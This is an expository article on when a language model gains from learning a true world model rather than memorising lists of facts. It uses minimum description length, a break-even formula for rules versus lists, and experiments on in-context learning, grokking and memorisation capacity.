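# When a true world model pays for itself in a language model: data frequency, model capacity and scale

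## What does it mean for a true world model to pay for itself?

A language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it on a very large body of text by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that the tokens that actually come next receive higher probabilities. The text comes from people, who are sometimes wrong, and a correct prediction counts the same in training whether the sentence is true or false.

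Some researchers nevertheless expect the procedure to favour truth. Predicting text well amounts to describing it briefly, and the shortest description of what many people write may well include a description of the world they are writing about. A predictor's world model is the part that represents how things are, rather than what people say about them. It takes up room in the network, and may or may not save as much room as it uses.

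### Prediction and code length

A code built from a predictor uses log2(1/p) bits to record an event to which the predictor gave probability p. Suppose a text begins "She put the kettle on the" and a model gives "stove" a probability of 1/8 as the next word. If "stove" comes next, recording it takes 3 bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A better model that gave the word a probability of 1/2 would need 1 bit, and a poor one that gave it 1/1024 would need 10. A passage's code length under a model is the total number of bits needed to record it this way.

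Arithmetic coding turns the model's probabilities into a compressed file. The coder divides the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces whose widths match the model's probabilities for the first token. It keeps the piece for the token that occurred, divides that piece in the same way for the next token, and continues to the end of the text, where it writes a binary number that identifies the final piece. More probable text leaves a wider final piece, which takes fewer digits to identify. Anyone with the same model can repeat the steps to recover the text exactly. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains that the training loss is, up to a choice of units, the length of this code, so a lower loss means a shorter file.

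*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) computed such code lengths for 80 models on newly published text from July 2026. Gemma-4-31B (31 billion parameters) compressed news articles to 7.46% of their original size, and Qwen3.5-0.8B (0.8 billion) compressed them to 10.81%. Neither figure includes the space needed to store the model. Leaving that out is sensible for ranking predictors, but the question here depends on it.

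### Rules, lists and the two-part code

A two-part code counts both the bits that describe the model and the bits still needed to describe the data once the model is known. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald writes the total as L(H) + L(D|H), where H is the hypothesis and D the data. Under this principle, a learner chooses the hypothesis that minimizes the sum. Adding detail to the hypothesis lengthens L(H) but can shorten L(D|H) by fitting the data more closely.

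A table of all sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 999 is a list, with a separate stored answer for each of a million cases. Each answer lies between 0 and 1,998 and so needs about 11 bits, which makes roughly 11 million bits for the table. The schoolbook method of adding column by column and carrying the one is a general rule, a compact procedure that covers many cases, including unseen ones. It fits into a program of perhaps a few thousand bits, yields every entry in the table, and also works for four-digit numbers, which the table doesn't cover. If the data contained only five sums, though, the list would be much shorter than the program, at 55 bits. The break-even number of sums lies somewhere between five and a million, and it depends on a few quantities that one can write down.

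A rule can be worth having even if it isn't exact. Grünwald gives the example of a table listing the heights from which someone dropped an object and the time each fall took. One can shorten the table by writing down the coefficients of Newton's law, the heights, and the small deviations of the measured times from the predicted ones. The deviations take far fewer bits than the raw times.

A piece of a model pays for itself, then, when the bits it saves on the data exceed the bits spent on describing it:

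L(D | model without it) − L(D | model with it) > L(model with it) − L(model without it)

Delétang and colleagues give an example of a whole model failing this test. They compressed one gigabyte of English Wikipedia with Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Without counting the model, the text shrank to 8.3% of its original size. Counting the model, at two bytes per parameter, the total came to 14,008.3% of the original, because the parameters take up 140 gigabytes. The older compression program gzip, whose own size is negligible, reached 32.3%. A network of only 3.2 million parameters did best of the three, at 17.7% including its parameters. Chinchilla compresses text well, but one gigabyte is too little text for the savings to offset the model's size. At the same compression rates, Chinchilla would match gzip after about 580 gigabytes, and Delétang and colleagues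 say that models of this kind need datasets of terabytes or more before they reduce the total size. In their smaller experiments, too, each dataset had its own best model size, and larger datasets supported larger models.

The two-part code is an idealisation of real training. Developers fix the number of parameters in advance, and the training loss has no L(H) term to penalise using them. The trade-off survives because a network has limited capacity, so storing one piece of knowledge leaves less room for the rest, and because learning takes examples. It also survives under prequential coding, an alternative that Delétang and colleagues mention, in which sender and receiver both train the same network as the text goes by. The total code length is then the length of the training script plus all the prediction losses along the way, and a rule adds to it through the extra loss that accumulates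 before the network has learned the rule.

### Rules and arbitrary facts

Some things have no rule behind them. Grünwald contrasts a sequence that repeats 0001 over and over, which a one-line program can print, with a sequence of fair coin tosses, for which the shortest program almost certainly contains the whole sequence. A birth date is much closer to the coin tosses. If we know only the century, there are about 36,500 possible days, and naming one takes about 15 bits. Knowing a thousand other people's birth dates hardly reduces that number.

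To store an arbitrary fact such as the date, a model uses 15 bits, plus some to link the date to the right person, and it saves up to 15 bits each time a text states the date. If only one text does, storing the date gains nothing, because the same bits have moved from the data into the model. If a thousand texts do, the saving is around 15,000 bits. Storing an arbitrary fact therefore saves bits overall only when that same fact is repeated, whereas a rule can save bits by covering many different cases, even if no single case occurs twice.

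A false birth date is exactly as long as the true one, so on its own the true date has no advantage in compression. Which of the two a model stores will depend mostly on how often each appears. The true date gains an advantage only when other text depends on it, such as the person's age in a newspaper report or the year they left school. Much human knowledge is similarly part lawful and part arbitrary, and the argument that compression favors truth rests mainly on the lawful part.

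### Why truth might compress

The basic argument that truth compresses is that true statements share a common source, unlike unrelated errors. For example, many kinds of text involve the street plan of a large city: directions, accident reports, property advertisements, novels, complaints about roadworks. The writers mostly never met, but their texts fit together because they describe the same city. A model that contains the street plan can use it to predict all of these texts. If one writer puts the station on the wrong side of the river and another swaps two street names, neither mistake helps to predict the other or anything else, so the model needs a separate entry for each.

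Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, states it formally for a collection of mathematical problems that appear with both right and wrong answers. An ideal learner must describe four things:

L(T1) + L(T2) + L(z) + Σ L(answer | its source)

Here T1 is the system behind the correct answers, T2 is whatever lies behind the wrong ones, and z records which of the two produced each answer. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x correctly simplifies to 2x + 15. If the wrong answers are random errors, such as 2x + 11 here and an unrelated one in the next problem, then T2 is a list of memorised answers, one per problem, and it grows with the collection. If the wrong answers all come from one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, then T2 is about as short as T1 and the advantage of truth disappears. The argument therefore covers random errors but not coherent ones,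 and it concerns an ideal learner. Krestnikov trained networks on such data and concluded that compression remains a motivation for the experiments, not a mechanism they measured.

The description still has to include the errors, because they are in the text and a good predictor has to give them some probability. But the shortest way to describe a mistake is often as a departure from the right answer, like the deviations from Newton's law in the table of falling objects. A pupil who forgets to carry writes a sum that is ten too small, and predicting that answer still requires the correct sum.

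In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) proves exactly how much of the world a perfect predictor of text needs to represent, in an idealised setting with a finite set of possible world states. Prediction loss reaches its minimum if and only if the model distinguishes every pair of states that would lead to different text in the training contexts. Confusing two such states raises the loss by an amount averaged over contexts, while confusing states that lead to the same text does not raise it at all. For example, if two states are equally likely and each would determine a different next word, a model that cannot tell them apart loses 1 bit in that context. If this happens in one context in a million, the average loss rises by only a millionth of a bit. Dalla Riva shows that any pressure towards simplicity removes such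 low-gain distinctions first. The theorem describes the best possible predictor and does not show that training finds it.

The theorem also limits what "true" can mean here, since a model can learn from text only the differences that show up in text. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) goes further, arguing that language models acquire the compressed picture of the world that humans carry in their heads, and not the world itself. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is more optimistic, proposing that as networks grow, those trained on images and those trained on text converge on one shared statistical model of reality. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports weaker agreement, with image and text models sharing broad categories but arranging the detail within them differently. Both arrangements could be accurate, but the difference somewhat weakens the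 case that models of the same world must converge. And where every writer shares the same mistake, nothing in the text would lead a predictor to depart from it.

### Yudkowsky's case against a human ceiling

Predicting a text can be much harder than producing it, as Yudkowsky (2023) points out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He therefore argues that training on human writing doesn't limit a model to the knowledge and blind spots of the people who wrote it. Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. Whoever wrote the list could pick the primes first and multiply them, but a model predicting each line from left to right has to factor the product. Similarly, a reporter only has to write down what happened, whereas a reader who wants to predict the next sentence of the story needs to know how events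 of that kind tend to go.

The same asymmetry applies to mistakes. People make errors without effort, but predicting which errors a given person will make requires understanding both the subject and the person. An observer who could do this could imitate the person convincingly, errors included, without being equally error-prone. Yudkowsky quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes of which the text is a shadow.

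An example that *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares shows how better prediction can require a world model. Doctors write case histories of a new disease that none of them understands. One records that a patient who keeps bats arrived with a cough and later developed a fever. A weak predictor can rely on how often "cough" and "fever" occur together. To predict better, the paper explains, a network eventually needs something like a theory of the disease, which none of the doctors had.

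Yudkowsky wrote in the essay that the training task is harder than being a human. Some commenters replied that the comparison makes little sense, since the task of being a human has no ceiling at human ability either. Their objection doesn't affect the narrower claim, which is enough here, that the training objective keeps rewarding better prediction after a model has matched the people who wrote the text. Another reader remarked that the question had become partly academic, because developers now also train models on synthetic data and human feedback. That is a fair point about how capable current systems can get, but they still begin with text prediction, which is the stage discussed here.

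The essay establishes what the task rewards in the limit, but not what a particular network will learn. In the example of the primes, the task rewards an ability that Yudkowsky grants GPT will not acquire for primes of any substantial size. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) observes that the known correspondences between prediction and compression hold at an idealised level and do not yet guarantee anything about concrete large language models. A true world model also does not guarantee true answers, since a false sentence may be likely to come next even when the model represents the facts correctly.

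### Finite data and finite size

A real network has a limited amount of text and a limited number of parameters, so a true world model is worth learning only under three conditions. One is that the same rule or fact must help prediction in enough contexts, meaning distinct questions or situations. A street plan is worth the bits needed to store it if it helps with ten thousand texts, but not if it helps with only two.

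The network also needs enough capacity, which is the amount of information it can hold after training. In Dalla Riva's setting, if no choice of parameters lets a network keep apart all the states that the text distinguishes, the network has to merge some of them, and its loss stays above the minimum however long it trains. Adding parameters helps, but developers usually add broader data at the same time, which can make the task harder again because new text brings new distinctions.

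Finally, there must be enough text on the topic. The total size of the training set is a poor guide to this. A trillion-word training set may include only three documents about one village's drainage rules, and whatever the model stores that applies only to that village has to be justified by better predictions on those three documents.

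## How many contexts does a general rule need before it beats a list?

The cost of a rule is fixed, while a list grows with every question it covers. Suppose that writing the rule down takes K bits and storing one answer takes b bits. A list for n contexts then takes n·b bits, and the rule becomes the shorter of the two when n passes the break-even number:

n = K / b

For the table of sums, where each answer takes 11 bits, an addition program of 3,300 bits would break even at 300 sums. Rules about the world are usually longer. If a rule takes K = 50,000 bits, about 6,000 characters of uncompressed text, and each answer takes b = 10 bits, enough to pick one out of 1,024, the rule breaks even at 5,000 contexts. With 1,000 contexts the rule is five times as long as the list, and with 100,000 it is a twentieth as long as the list.

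### The cost of exceptions

This calculation assumes that what people write always agrees with the rule. Let d be the share of contexts in which the popular answer differs from the rule's. To predict the text, a model that contains the rule must also record which contexts these are and what people write in them.

Recording where the exceptions are takes one yes-or-no flag per context. If a share d of the flags say "exception", an efficient code spends on average

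h(d) = d·log2(1/d) + (1 − d)·log2(1/(1 − d))

bits on each flag, a quantity known as the binary entropy. At d = 0.1, an exception flag costs 3.32 bits and occurs in a tenth of contexts, while the opposite flag costs 0.15 bits and occurs in the rest, which averages to 0.47. Each exception also needs its own stored answer of b bits, or d·b bits per context on average. The rule with its exceptions therefore takes K + n·(h(d) + d·b) bits, against n·b for the list, and the two are equal at

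n = K / (b − h(d) − d·b)

The denominator is the number of bits that the rule saves in each context. With K = 50,000 and b = 10, the formula gives these values:

| Share of exceptions (d) | Flags, bits per context | Stored exceptions, bits per context | Saving per context | Break-even number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 1 | 8.53 | about 5,900 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 12,500 |
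| 0.9 | 0.47 | 9 | 0.53 | about 94,000 |

When the popular answer is sometimes wrong, the true rule needs more contexts to beat a list, but it seldom loses its advantage. It needs 17% more contexts if the popular answer is wrong in one context in ten, and 2.5 times as many if it is wrong in half of them. Even a rule that matches the popular answer only one time in ten eventually beats a list, because guessing among 1,024 answers would match it far less often. The saving reaches zero only when the popular answer departs from the rule in about 99.7% of contexts.

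That tolerance requires many possible answers. For a yes-or-no question, b is 1, and an exception needs no stored answer because only one alternative remains, so the rule saves 1 − h(d) bits per context. A 50,000-bit rule needs 50,000 contexts to break even with a list if the popular answer is always right, and about 94,000 if it is wrong in a tenth of them. If it is wrong in half, the rule saves nothing, because it predicts the popular answer no better than a coin toss.

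More accurate text does not make up for a shortage of contexts. On a topic with 200 contexts, the list takes 2,000 bits, so a 50,000-bit rule is 25 times as long as the list. The rule could save bits only if the model already held most of it for other purposes. For instance, a network that has learned arithmetic needs far fewer extra bits for the rules of one local tax.

### Repeats are not new contexts

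The n in the formula counts distinct contexts, not documents. Once a list or a rule gives the answer to a question, predicting that answer again takes almost no extra bits, so repetition doesn't affect the choice between them. A million copies of "7 × 8 = 56" are a good reason to store that answer, but they count as only one context in favor of learning multiplication. Answers that differ from the popular one don't affect the choice either, because recording them takes as many bits with a list as with a rule.

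It can take a lot of text to cover many contexts. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the coupon collector's problem. If each training example covers one of n concepts at random, it takes about n log n examples on average to see all of them, and after that most examples are redundant. For 5,000 equally common contexts, this comes to about 45,000 examples. In real text, a few popular questions make up much of the text, so covering the rare ones takes even more examples.

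### A false rule saves just as much

The formula doesn't depend on whether the rule is true, so a false rule with the same K and the same share of exceptions has the same break-even number. The true rule has an advantage only if it is shorter or agrees with more of what people write.

A false rule can shorten the description at far fewer contexts than a true rule needs. Suppose that each rule takes 50,000 bits, and that the popular answer follows the false rule in 90% of contexts and the true rule in the other 10%. The false rule, with the true answers listed as exceptions, becomes shorter than a plain list at about 5,900 contexts. Adding the true rule would make it unnecessary to list those answers, but this saves only 0.1 × 10 = 1 bit per context, so it takes 50,000 contexts to offset the length of the true rule. Between 5,900 and 50,000 contexts, the shortest description contains the false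 rule and lists the true answers individually.

This fits the theory behind the formula. Jorma Rissanen, who began developing the minimum description length principle in 1978, treated models as languages for describing regularities in data and did not assume that any of them was the true source. Grünwald describes the principle as a strategy, "choose simple models at small sample sizes", rather than a claim about how the world works, in reply to critics who say it naively assumes that simple models are more likely to be true. The strategy can work well even in a very complicated world, because a small sample contains too little information to identify the right complex model.

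### How long is a rule?

K is the least certain number in the formula. The same hypothesis can have a long description in one code and a short one in another, which Grünwald presents as the main weakness of the simple two-part code. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same data differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. A difference of 10,000 bits would move the break-even number in our example by 1,000 contexts. That would hardly matter for a topic with a million contexts, but it could determine whether the rule beats the list for a topic with a few thousand.

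Counting parameters doesn't determine K either. Grünwald describes two formulas from psychology, Stevens' and Fechner's, that each use two free parameters to relate the physical strength of a stimulus to how strong it feels. When researchers generated samples of four points from Fechner's formula and fitted both formulas to each sample, Stevens' fitted better in 67% of trials, because it is flexible enough to follow the noise. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues note in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, still have no principled, universal measure of complexity.

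Starting in 1984, Rissanen avoided the problem with codes that don't encode the hypothesis separately. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) surveys the methods that developed from this work. One of them, prequential coding, also helps to answer the most serious objection to the argument.

### The objection that parameters are free

The training loss has no L(H) term, so it doesn't penalize a parameter that stores part of a list any more than one that stores part of a rule. If so, K doesn't affect training, and the break-even number describes a tradeoff that doesn't arise when a network is trained.

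*Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) observes that the usual score for language models is not a compression rate, because it has no term for the complexity of the model. With 100,000 distinct words, a table that predicts each word from the previous one needs ten billion parameters, and a table that uses the previous two needs a million billion. Neural networks can also use their parameters to store a list. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, cite image classifiers that reached 100% accuracy on training images whose labels were random, so there was no rule to find.

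The objection is slightly overstated, since developers commonly add weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) argues that this penalty leads to something very like the break-even number. A memorising mechanism needs larger parameters with every example it must cover, while a general one does not, so at some critical dataset size the two are equally efficient. But weight decay penalises the size of the parameters, not description length in bits. Three further replies to the objection do not rely on weight decay.

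### Limited capacity

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained transformers on random strings, which contain no patterns to generalise from, and found that the networks retained about 3.6 bits of information per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits. They mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits of capacity per token, too little to store the training text as a list.

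Every stored bit therefore takes up capacity that could have improved predictions elsewhere. If a rule and a list predict equally well, the shorter one is better whenever that lost improvement is above zero. Its size therefore doesn't change the break-even number of contexts. (Similarly, the critical dataset size of Varma and colleagues does not depend on the strength of the weight decay, as long as there is some.) The size of the lost improvement does determine whether the network should store either of them or leave the topic out and accept the higher loss.

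This reply justifies the break-even number for a network that is short of room. If the network has room to spare, storing the list takes no space needed for anything else, and the reply gives no reason to prefer the rule. At the rate that Morris and colleagues measured, 5,000 ten-bit answers would fit into about 14,000 parameters, so a network trained on a single small task may easily have space for the whole list. But networks with spare room don't always memorise. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) found small transformers that learned a general solution straight away although they could have memorised the training set. They attribute this to those networks generalising faster than they memorised, whereas larger ones memorised faster.

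### The data spent while learning

In Blier and Ollivier's version of prequential coding, Alice and Bob have the same set of images, but only Alice has the labels. She sends Bob the first batch of labels without using the network, and each of them trains a copy of the network on that batch. She then uses the partly trained network's predictions to encode the next batch, and they repeat the process until Bob has all the labels. Bob also ends up with the trained network, without Alice having sent him any of its parameters.

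Blier and Ollivier tested prequential coding on CIFAR10, which contains 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Sending the labels without a model takes 166,000 bits. A two-part code for a network with a million 32-bit parameters takes 32 million bits for the parameters alone. The prequential code took 45,300 bits, with a network that reached 93.3% accuracy on test images. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, it reduced the labels from 199,000 bits to 4,100. Networks with far more parameters than training examples can therefore compress the training labels, even when the total includes the bits used while learning the model.

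K shows up here as poor predictions early in training. On CIFAR10, the best network was encoding new labels in fewer bits than the uniform code after 1,000 examples, but it needed 5,000 to make up for its bad start. In our example, a learner that only keeps a list needs 10 bits for every new context for as long as new contexts arrive, while one that acquires the rule stops needing them once it has done so. A K of 50,000 bits is equivalent to 5,000 contexts in which that learner had to guess blindly. Language models that go through their training text only once are in much the same position, because they have to predict each new passage before they have trained on it, and a stored answer to some other question doesn't help.

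Researchers estimate K from a training run by computing the regret, which is the prequential code length of the data minus its code length under the final network. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved that the expected regret is at least as large as the expected description length of the trained parameters, measured with the distribution over parameters that training produces. Their proof needs a condition that fails when a network fits its data badly or memorises it very strongly. They tested the regret only on image classifiers, where it correlated above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance, and they leave large-scale pretraining as an open question. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) estimates a model's description length from its loss curve in the same way and calls the method useful but not rigorous.

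The regret depends on which loss one subtracts. A network that has memorised random labels has almost no loss on them, so subtracting that loss leaves a regret about as long as the full list. Donoway and colleagues instead subtract the loss on new examples. For random labels, the result is then zero on average, because the list does not help with new examples. Their measure therefore counts the bits used for rules but not those used for lists.

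Code lengths measured this way predict some of what networks learn. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on digit images in which the colour and a small watermark also gave clues to the label. They used prequential coding to estimate the fixed code length for learning each clue. They then divided the difference in fixed code length by the difference in code length per example to predict the amount of data at which a network should switch from one clue to another. This is the break-even formula applied to two rules instead of a rule and a list. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

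How hard a rule is to learn depends on the learner as well as the rule. Donoway and colleagues point out that one well-chosen example can be enough to settle which of many candidate rules applies, if the learner has already narrowed them down. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes later rules easier to learn for a similar reason. A rule that needs 5,000 contexts to beat a list in an untrained network could therefore need only a few dozen in a network that has already learned most of what the rule requires.

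Prequential coding shows that learning a rule takes data and that a list cannot keep the loss low on new contexts. It does not explain why training would arrive at the rule. Each update reduces the loss on text the network has just seen, and a stored answer would reduce that loss equally well.

### A bias towards simple functions

The reason may be that most settings of a network's parameters produce simple behaviour, as *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) proposed. Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), using networks with seven binary inputs and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations. If the network trains on 64 of them, 2^64 functions fit the training data perfectly, and a learner that picked one of these at random would do no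 better than chance on the other 64.

Mingard and colleagues drew parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function each network computed. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity. A probability of 2^−K corresponds to a code length of K bits, so the network's architecture penalises complexity even though the loss does not. Drawing larger random weights weakened this bias. Networks with the weaker bias still gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability, but they generalised much worse when the target was simple. The number of functions of complexity K grows as 2^K, so even a strong preference for simple functions can be too weak to offset the number of complex ones.

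*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, 2025) connects the description length of a trained network to how many parameter settings give nearly the same loss. The larger the region these settings occupy, the fewer bits it takes to specify a point inside it, so a network with billions of parameters can have a short description.

This is the only one of the three replies that explains why a network with spare capacity would learn a rule rather than a list. But its evidence comes mostly from small networks, and Mingard and colleagues found that the bias did not help when the target function was complex, as a list of arbitrary facts is. The bias also favours short rules whether or not they are true. In the theory of Marty and colleagues, a network learns a simple shortcut instead of a more accurate but longer rule until there is enough data for the gain in accuracy to outweigh the extra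 length.

Training may not find a short solution even when one exists. Shaw and colleagues built a simple, general solution to an algorithmic task by hand and designed a training objective that penalises description length. The handmade solution scored well on this objective, but standard optimisers starting from random parameters failed to find anything like it. Above the break-even number of contexts, a rule describes the text more briefly than a list does, but a network may need many more contexts to learn the rule, and it may never learn it.

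## Do trained networks switch from a list to a rule, and does size change the switch?

Several groups have tested whether trained networks switch from a list to a rule as the break-even calculation predicts. They choose a problem with a known general rule, vary how many contexts the training data covers, and check whether the trained network's answers match the rule or a list. Some also vary the network's size to see whether spare capacity for a list delays the switch.

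### A threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression tasks, each defined by a hidden set of eight weights. Each training sequence contained up to 16 examples from one task, and each example paired eight random input numbers with their weighted sum plus noise. The network had to predict each output from the examples before it. Its parameters stay fixed while it processes a sequence, so it has to infer the task from the examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning.

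The training data contained a fixed number of tasks, up to about a million, with fresh inputs and noise in every sequence. A network could store these tasks as a list and use the examples only to identify the current one. It could instead use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the weights from the examples alone and so also works for tasks absent from training. The ideal predictions of both strategies have exact formulas, so Raventós and colleagues could compare a network's predictions with each.

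With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the list, doing well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. To locate the switch, Raventós and colleagues kept the number of tasks fixed in each comparison and trained on more sequences per task. The extra sequences made the network more like the list below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and more like ridge regression above it.

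The result above the threshold is surprising because the list has the lower training loss. Weights are easier to estimate from a few noisy examples when only 30,000 sets are possible than when any weights are. Repetition did not affect the choice in the break-even calculation, but here the list saves a few more bits with every further sequence from a known task. Even so, the network moved towards the rule above the threshold.

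The threshold also grew with the complexity of the tasks, roughly in proportion to the number of weights in each task. It was about 16,000 tasks with eight weights, 33,000 with 16 and 66,000 with 32. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derived a similar transition mathematically for a simplified transformer, again measuring the number of tasks relative to the number of weights.

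A smaller transformer, with half as many layers and half the width, switched from a list to a rule somewhere between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, about an eighth as many as the larger one needed. Making the small network wider or deeper raised its threshold, but widening the large one had no effect. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but made predictions worse. Raventós and colleagues concluded that capacity raises the threshold only up to a point.

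### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, propose a formula for the switch and test it in three settings. The first is the regression problem. In the second, each task is an urn with its own proportions of ball types, and the network predicts the next ball from those already drawn. The third is a classification problem, in which the network sees a series of items with arbitrary labels and must then label a noisy copy of one of them.

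In each setting, training covers D tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues define two ideal strategies. The memorising predictor, M, averages the predictions of these D tasks alone, weighting each task by how well it fits the sequence so far. The generalising predictor, G, covers every task that the process that generated the training tasks could have produced.

Suppose training used two urns of red and blue balls, one with 90% red balls and the other with 50%. A sequence begins with six red balls and two blue ones. M assigns a probability of 58% to the first urn and 42% to the second, which gives red a probability of 0.73 on the next draw. G adds one to each colour's count and gives red a probability of 7/10. These estimates are close, but for a new urn with 10% red balls, G's estimate approaches 0.1 as the draws accumulate, while M's never falls below 0.5.

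Wurgaft and colleagues treat a trained network as a weighted average of M and G. The logarithm of the odds in favour of M, after an amount of training N, is

η(N, D) = γN^(1−α)·ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

The network behaves mainly like the list when η is positive and mainly like the rule when η is negative. The weight on M is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), so the switch between them is fairly sudden.

In the loss term, ΔL(D) is the average loss of G minus that of M on the training tasks, which measures how much better the list predicts them. This advantage adds up during training, but more slowly than N grows, because the loss of neural networks typically falls with diminishing returns. The parameter α describes how quickly the returns diminish, and the constant γ sets the scale.

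The complexity term measures how much longer the list's description is than the rule's. Up to a constant factor, it equals K_M^β − K_G^β, where K_M and K_G are the description lengths of the two predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated these lengths by compressing each predictor's code and data with several ordinary compression programs and taking the smallest result. K_M grows with D because M stores every task, while K_G stays the same. The exponent β sets the strength of the network's complexity penalty. If M takes 10,000 bits and G takes 1,000, the difference is 9,000 when β is 1, but only about 68 when β is 0.5.

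The formula is a version of the two-part code, with exponents that adjust both parts for how networks learn. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only α, β and γ, using checkpoints from 11 training runs, and then compared the formula's predictions with the networks' across a range of values of N and D, including some they had not used for fitting. They repeated this for 72 maps of behaviour, with different network widths, sequence lengths and task sizes. On average, R² (the share of variation explained) was 0.97 for regression, rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns, and agreement was 0.92 for classification.

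This is strong evidence that a trade-off between loss and complexity describes the switch, at least where two strategies account for nearly all of the behaviour. The evidence for the exact form of the complexity term is weaker. As Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge, the size of a compressed program is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a transformer to implement. The fitted β can also compensate for some of the error.

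### Why long training can bring the list back

In the formula, the complexity term stays constant during training while the loss term keeps growing. A network can therefore learn the rule early on, because the rule is simpler, and later replace it with the list, because the list fits the training tasks better. The changeover comes when the two terms are equal, at

N* = [ΔK(D)^β / (γΔL(D))]^(1/(1−α))

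With more tasks, the numerator grows because the list gets longer, and the denominator shrinks because a long enough list predicts almost the same things as the rule. N* therefore grows faster than linearly with D. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the fraction in brackets would quadruple the training needed. In the urn experiments, the changeover time rose this steeply, and with the most tasks the list returned even later than the formula predicted. Once the two predictors are practically identical, N* can become infinite, and the network keeps the rule however long it trains.

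Raventós and colleagues trained their small transformers four times as long and found the threshold unchanged. Networks trained on more tasks than the threshold moved only towards the rule. Wurgaft and colleagues instead found that networks trained on many urns still drifted slowly towards the list. If Wurgaft and colleagues are right, what looks like a fixed threshold is partly the number of tasks above which the list takes longer to return than anyone has trained. In both accounts, networks are least likely to use the rule when they train on a few contexts repeated many times.

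### Grokking and the growing cost of a list

Networks can also learn the list first and the rule much later, which researchers call grokking. The usual example is modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. If that number is 113, there are 12,769 different problems. A small network trained on some of them may soon answer all of those correctly but fail on the rest, then learn to answer the rest after many more passes through the same examples.

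Varma and colleagues argue that a network learns the list faster, but weight decay gradually shifts it to the rule because the rule works with smaller parameters. To measure a list on its own, they trained one-layer transformers on sums with random answers, which no rule can predict. The more examples these networks had to memorize, the larger their parameters had to be to reach a given level of confidence. Networks that relied almost entirely on the rule needed parameters of the same size regardless of the number of examples. Results varied a lot between runs, and the most efficient lists needed smaller parameters than some of the rules did.

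If this explanation is right, removing training examples should make a network stop using a rule it has already learned. Varma and colleagues took networks that answered every sum correctly and continued training them on a small subset of the same sums. When the subset was below a critical size, accuracy on the other sums fell to almost zero, although nothing in the remaining data contradicted the rule. Changing the strength of weight decay did not change the critical size. With training sets near that size, at least 6 of 200 runs clearly ended up with a mixture of list and rule and reached middling accuracy.

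This is the closest experimental counterpart to the break-even number, because only the number of contexts changed. The explanation relies on weight decay, but grokking sometimes happens without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that training has a similar bias even without weight decay. They also point out that modular addition can be solved only with a list or a complete rule, whereas predicting language involves many partial mechanisms that differ in efficiency and in how fast they develop.

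*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) measured how long grokking takes in 384 configurations of small networks without attention. Doubling the share of possible sums in the training set cut the number of steps by a factor of about four. Doubling the network's width cut it by a factor of only about 1.2, an estimate based on three widths. Fewer than 60% of the networks with the weakest weight decay generalised within 150,000 steps, while nearly all of those with strong weight decay did. Kataria conjectures that weak weight decay can prevent generalisation permanently, but the step limit makes this hard to distinguish from slow learning. The results of Varma and colleagues suggest that weight decay affects the speed of the switch more than its final outcome.

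### Does the list run out of room or out of time?

The simplest explanation of the switch is that the list no longer fits in the network. Morris and colleagues observed something like this on real text. They measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. This capacity depends on more than the precision at which each parameter is stored, since doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised it only from 3.51 to 3.83.

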